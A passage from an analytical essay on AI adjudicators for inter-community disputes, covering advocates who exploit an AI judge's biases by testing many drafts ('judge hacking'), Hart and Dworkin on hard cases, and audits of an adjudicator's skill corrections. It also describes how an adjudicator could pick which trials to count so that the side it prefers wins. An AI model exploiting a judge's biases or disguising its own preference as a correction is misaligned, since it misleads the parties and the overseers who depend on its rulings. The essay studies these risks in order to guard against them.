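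The advocates will improve as well. If A and B can hire models as capable as the adjudicator, and A can use more computing power on this dispute than the adjudicator can, the adjudicator has no advantage over A. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. A community that can practise on a copy of the adjudicator could learn to exploit its biases without finding any new arguments.

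Suppose A's drafts are all equally good, but the adjudicator's leaning varies slightly with the wording, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. If A tests 100 drafts and submits the one the adjudicator favours most, that draft will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. This adds 0.75 to the log-odds and raises A's chance of winning from 40% to 59%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, A's chance would still rise to 46%. A gains less if B can test drafts too. If B tests 25 drafts to A's 100, A's chance is only 44% even with the larger standard deviation, because each extra draft adds less than the one before. Preventing everyone from obtaining copies of the adjudicator would also help, if that were possible.

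The adjudicator might also misunderstand what a community values. It may have read every published text on the obligation between generations and still not know what A's members mean when they promise to repay their schooling. Some may regard the promise as a debt and others as a vow that money can't discharge. Even if the adjudicator guessed correctly, the members might reasonably want to speak for themselves. The strongest argument for B may also be one that B would refuse to make. An adjudicator working alone might strike down the charge because A had overstated its costs, when B objects to any charge for leaving and would rather lose than have a precedent that allows a fair charge.

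The claim is most plausible when the two sides agree on the facts but dispute what a rule means. A much better adjudicator might then need each side to say little more than what it wants and why. In disputes over facts, or over what a community's practices mean to its members, it would still need someone to provide the relevant information.

### When the rules give no agreed answer

An adjudicator that thinks of every argument may still not know which should win. The example has assumed that B's case deserves three wins in five, but the meaning of "obstruct" is a hard question, and there may be no merits to correct towards. Two legal philosophers gave opposite answers on whether such merits exist.

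The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rules have a settled core and an uncertain edge. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover roller skates. At the edge, he thought, existing law does not settle the answer, so the judge has discretion and must choose between the possible readings much as a legislator would, within limits and for reasons. A locked gate falls within the core of "obstruct", and the education charge is probably at the edge.

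If Hart is right, no correction can bring the ruling on the charge closer to the correct answer, because the law doesn't contain one yet. A correction can still make the ruling fairer. The adjudicator is making a rule for every community, and A shouldn't get to write it by hiring a better advocate. The three-in-five benchmark then describes the result of a fair contest rather than the probability that B is right. Hart's view also suggests that the adjudicator could instead say that the rule doesn't settle the matter and ask the communities to amend it. That takes time, and A may be just as influential in a vote as in a hearing.

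AI judges may be bad at recognizing such questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on questions without a consensus answer. The models were fairly neutral when answering directly but much more likely to take a stance when judging, even though the instructions for comparing two answers allowed a tie. An adjudicator could therefore rule confidently on a question that the same model would treat as open in conversation.

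Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard cases have right answers. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that the law contains principles as well as rules. In an 1889 case, for example, a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who works out which principles best fit and justify the law as a whole. He thought a right answer could exist even if lawyers never agreed on what Hercules would decide.

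On this view, corrections can aim at a right answer, and the adjudicator should try to reason like Hercules. It should build the best case for each side and be wary of skill discounts, because discarding a sound point moves it further from that answer. A discount would be justified only for the part of A's skill that misleads.

Hercules would have difficulty here because he looks for principles that fit past rulings, and A, as a repeat player, may have shaped that record by choosing which cases to settle and which to fight. He also has to justify the law by the best available political morality, but these communities live apart because they disagree about morality, so the principles they share may be too few to settle the question.

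Nobody can check what Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would decide, so an adjudicator that corrects "towards the merits" on a hard question is in practice correcting towards its own opinion. It could aim more modestly for rulings that don't change when the advocates do. Hart and Dworkin could both accept this aim, Hart because new law should not favour whichever side can afford better advocates, and Dworkin because the right answer doesn't depend on who argues for it. Swapping the advocates between sides can also test whether an adjudicator meets it. But passing this test isn't sufficient, because an adjudicator that always ruled for A would pass too.

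### Who checks the correction

Each of these methods also lets the adjudicator reweight arguments to get the result it prefers and call that an allowance for skill. The measurements of skill are too imprecise to prevent this. If A's advocate won 70 of 100 trials, the margin of error runs from about 61% to 79%. Correcting for skill could then move the adjudicator's 65% leaning towards A to anywhere between 54% and 33%, so the adjudicator could decide which side wins by selecting which trials to count.

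The communities could limit the adjudicator's power over corrections by setting the method before any dispute begins. They would decide how many trials to run, on which kinds of case, how large a discount may be, and what happens when a side swap gives no clear result. The adjudicator would publish which way it leaned before and after each correction. Anyone could then count how often corrections changed the winner and check whether the same communities kept benefiting.

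Publication helps only if the parties can use it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI-assisted process must be transparent enough for the parties to probe and challenge its choices of method. It also raises the question of how to stop parties who know more about AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who know less. A would be much better than B at disputing a skill estimate, so letting the parties challenge the correction gives A another argument it is likely to win. An independent auditor, paid by all the communities, could check the correction instead. A simple test would be to swap the names of A and B throughout a finished case and run it again. If the swap changes how the correction treats each side, the auditor has found a bias without having to decide who was right.

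A second adjudicator could review corrections that changed the result, but more copies of the same model would add little. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and no way of combining their views significantly improved accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In diverse panels, they were more likely to abandon a wrong one. In *On Bias Amplification and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that debate between AI judges sharply amplified biases such as favouring an answer because of its position. The reviewers should therefore be different models, preferably from different developers, and should record their votes before seeing one another's reasons.

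The parties' own advocates are a check as well, because the side that loses by a correction has good reason to look for mistakes in it. An adjudicator that investigates, argues both sides and adjusts the result needs this check more than an adjudicator that only listens does. Even if the adjudicator could make B's case without B's advocate, B would still need someone to read the correction and object to it.
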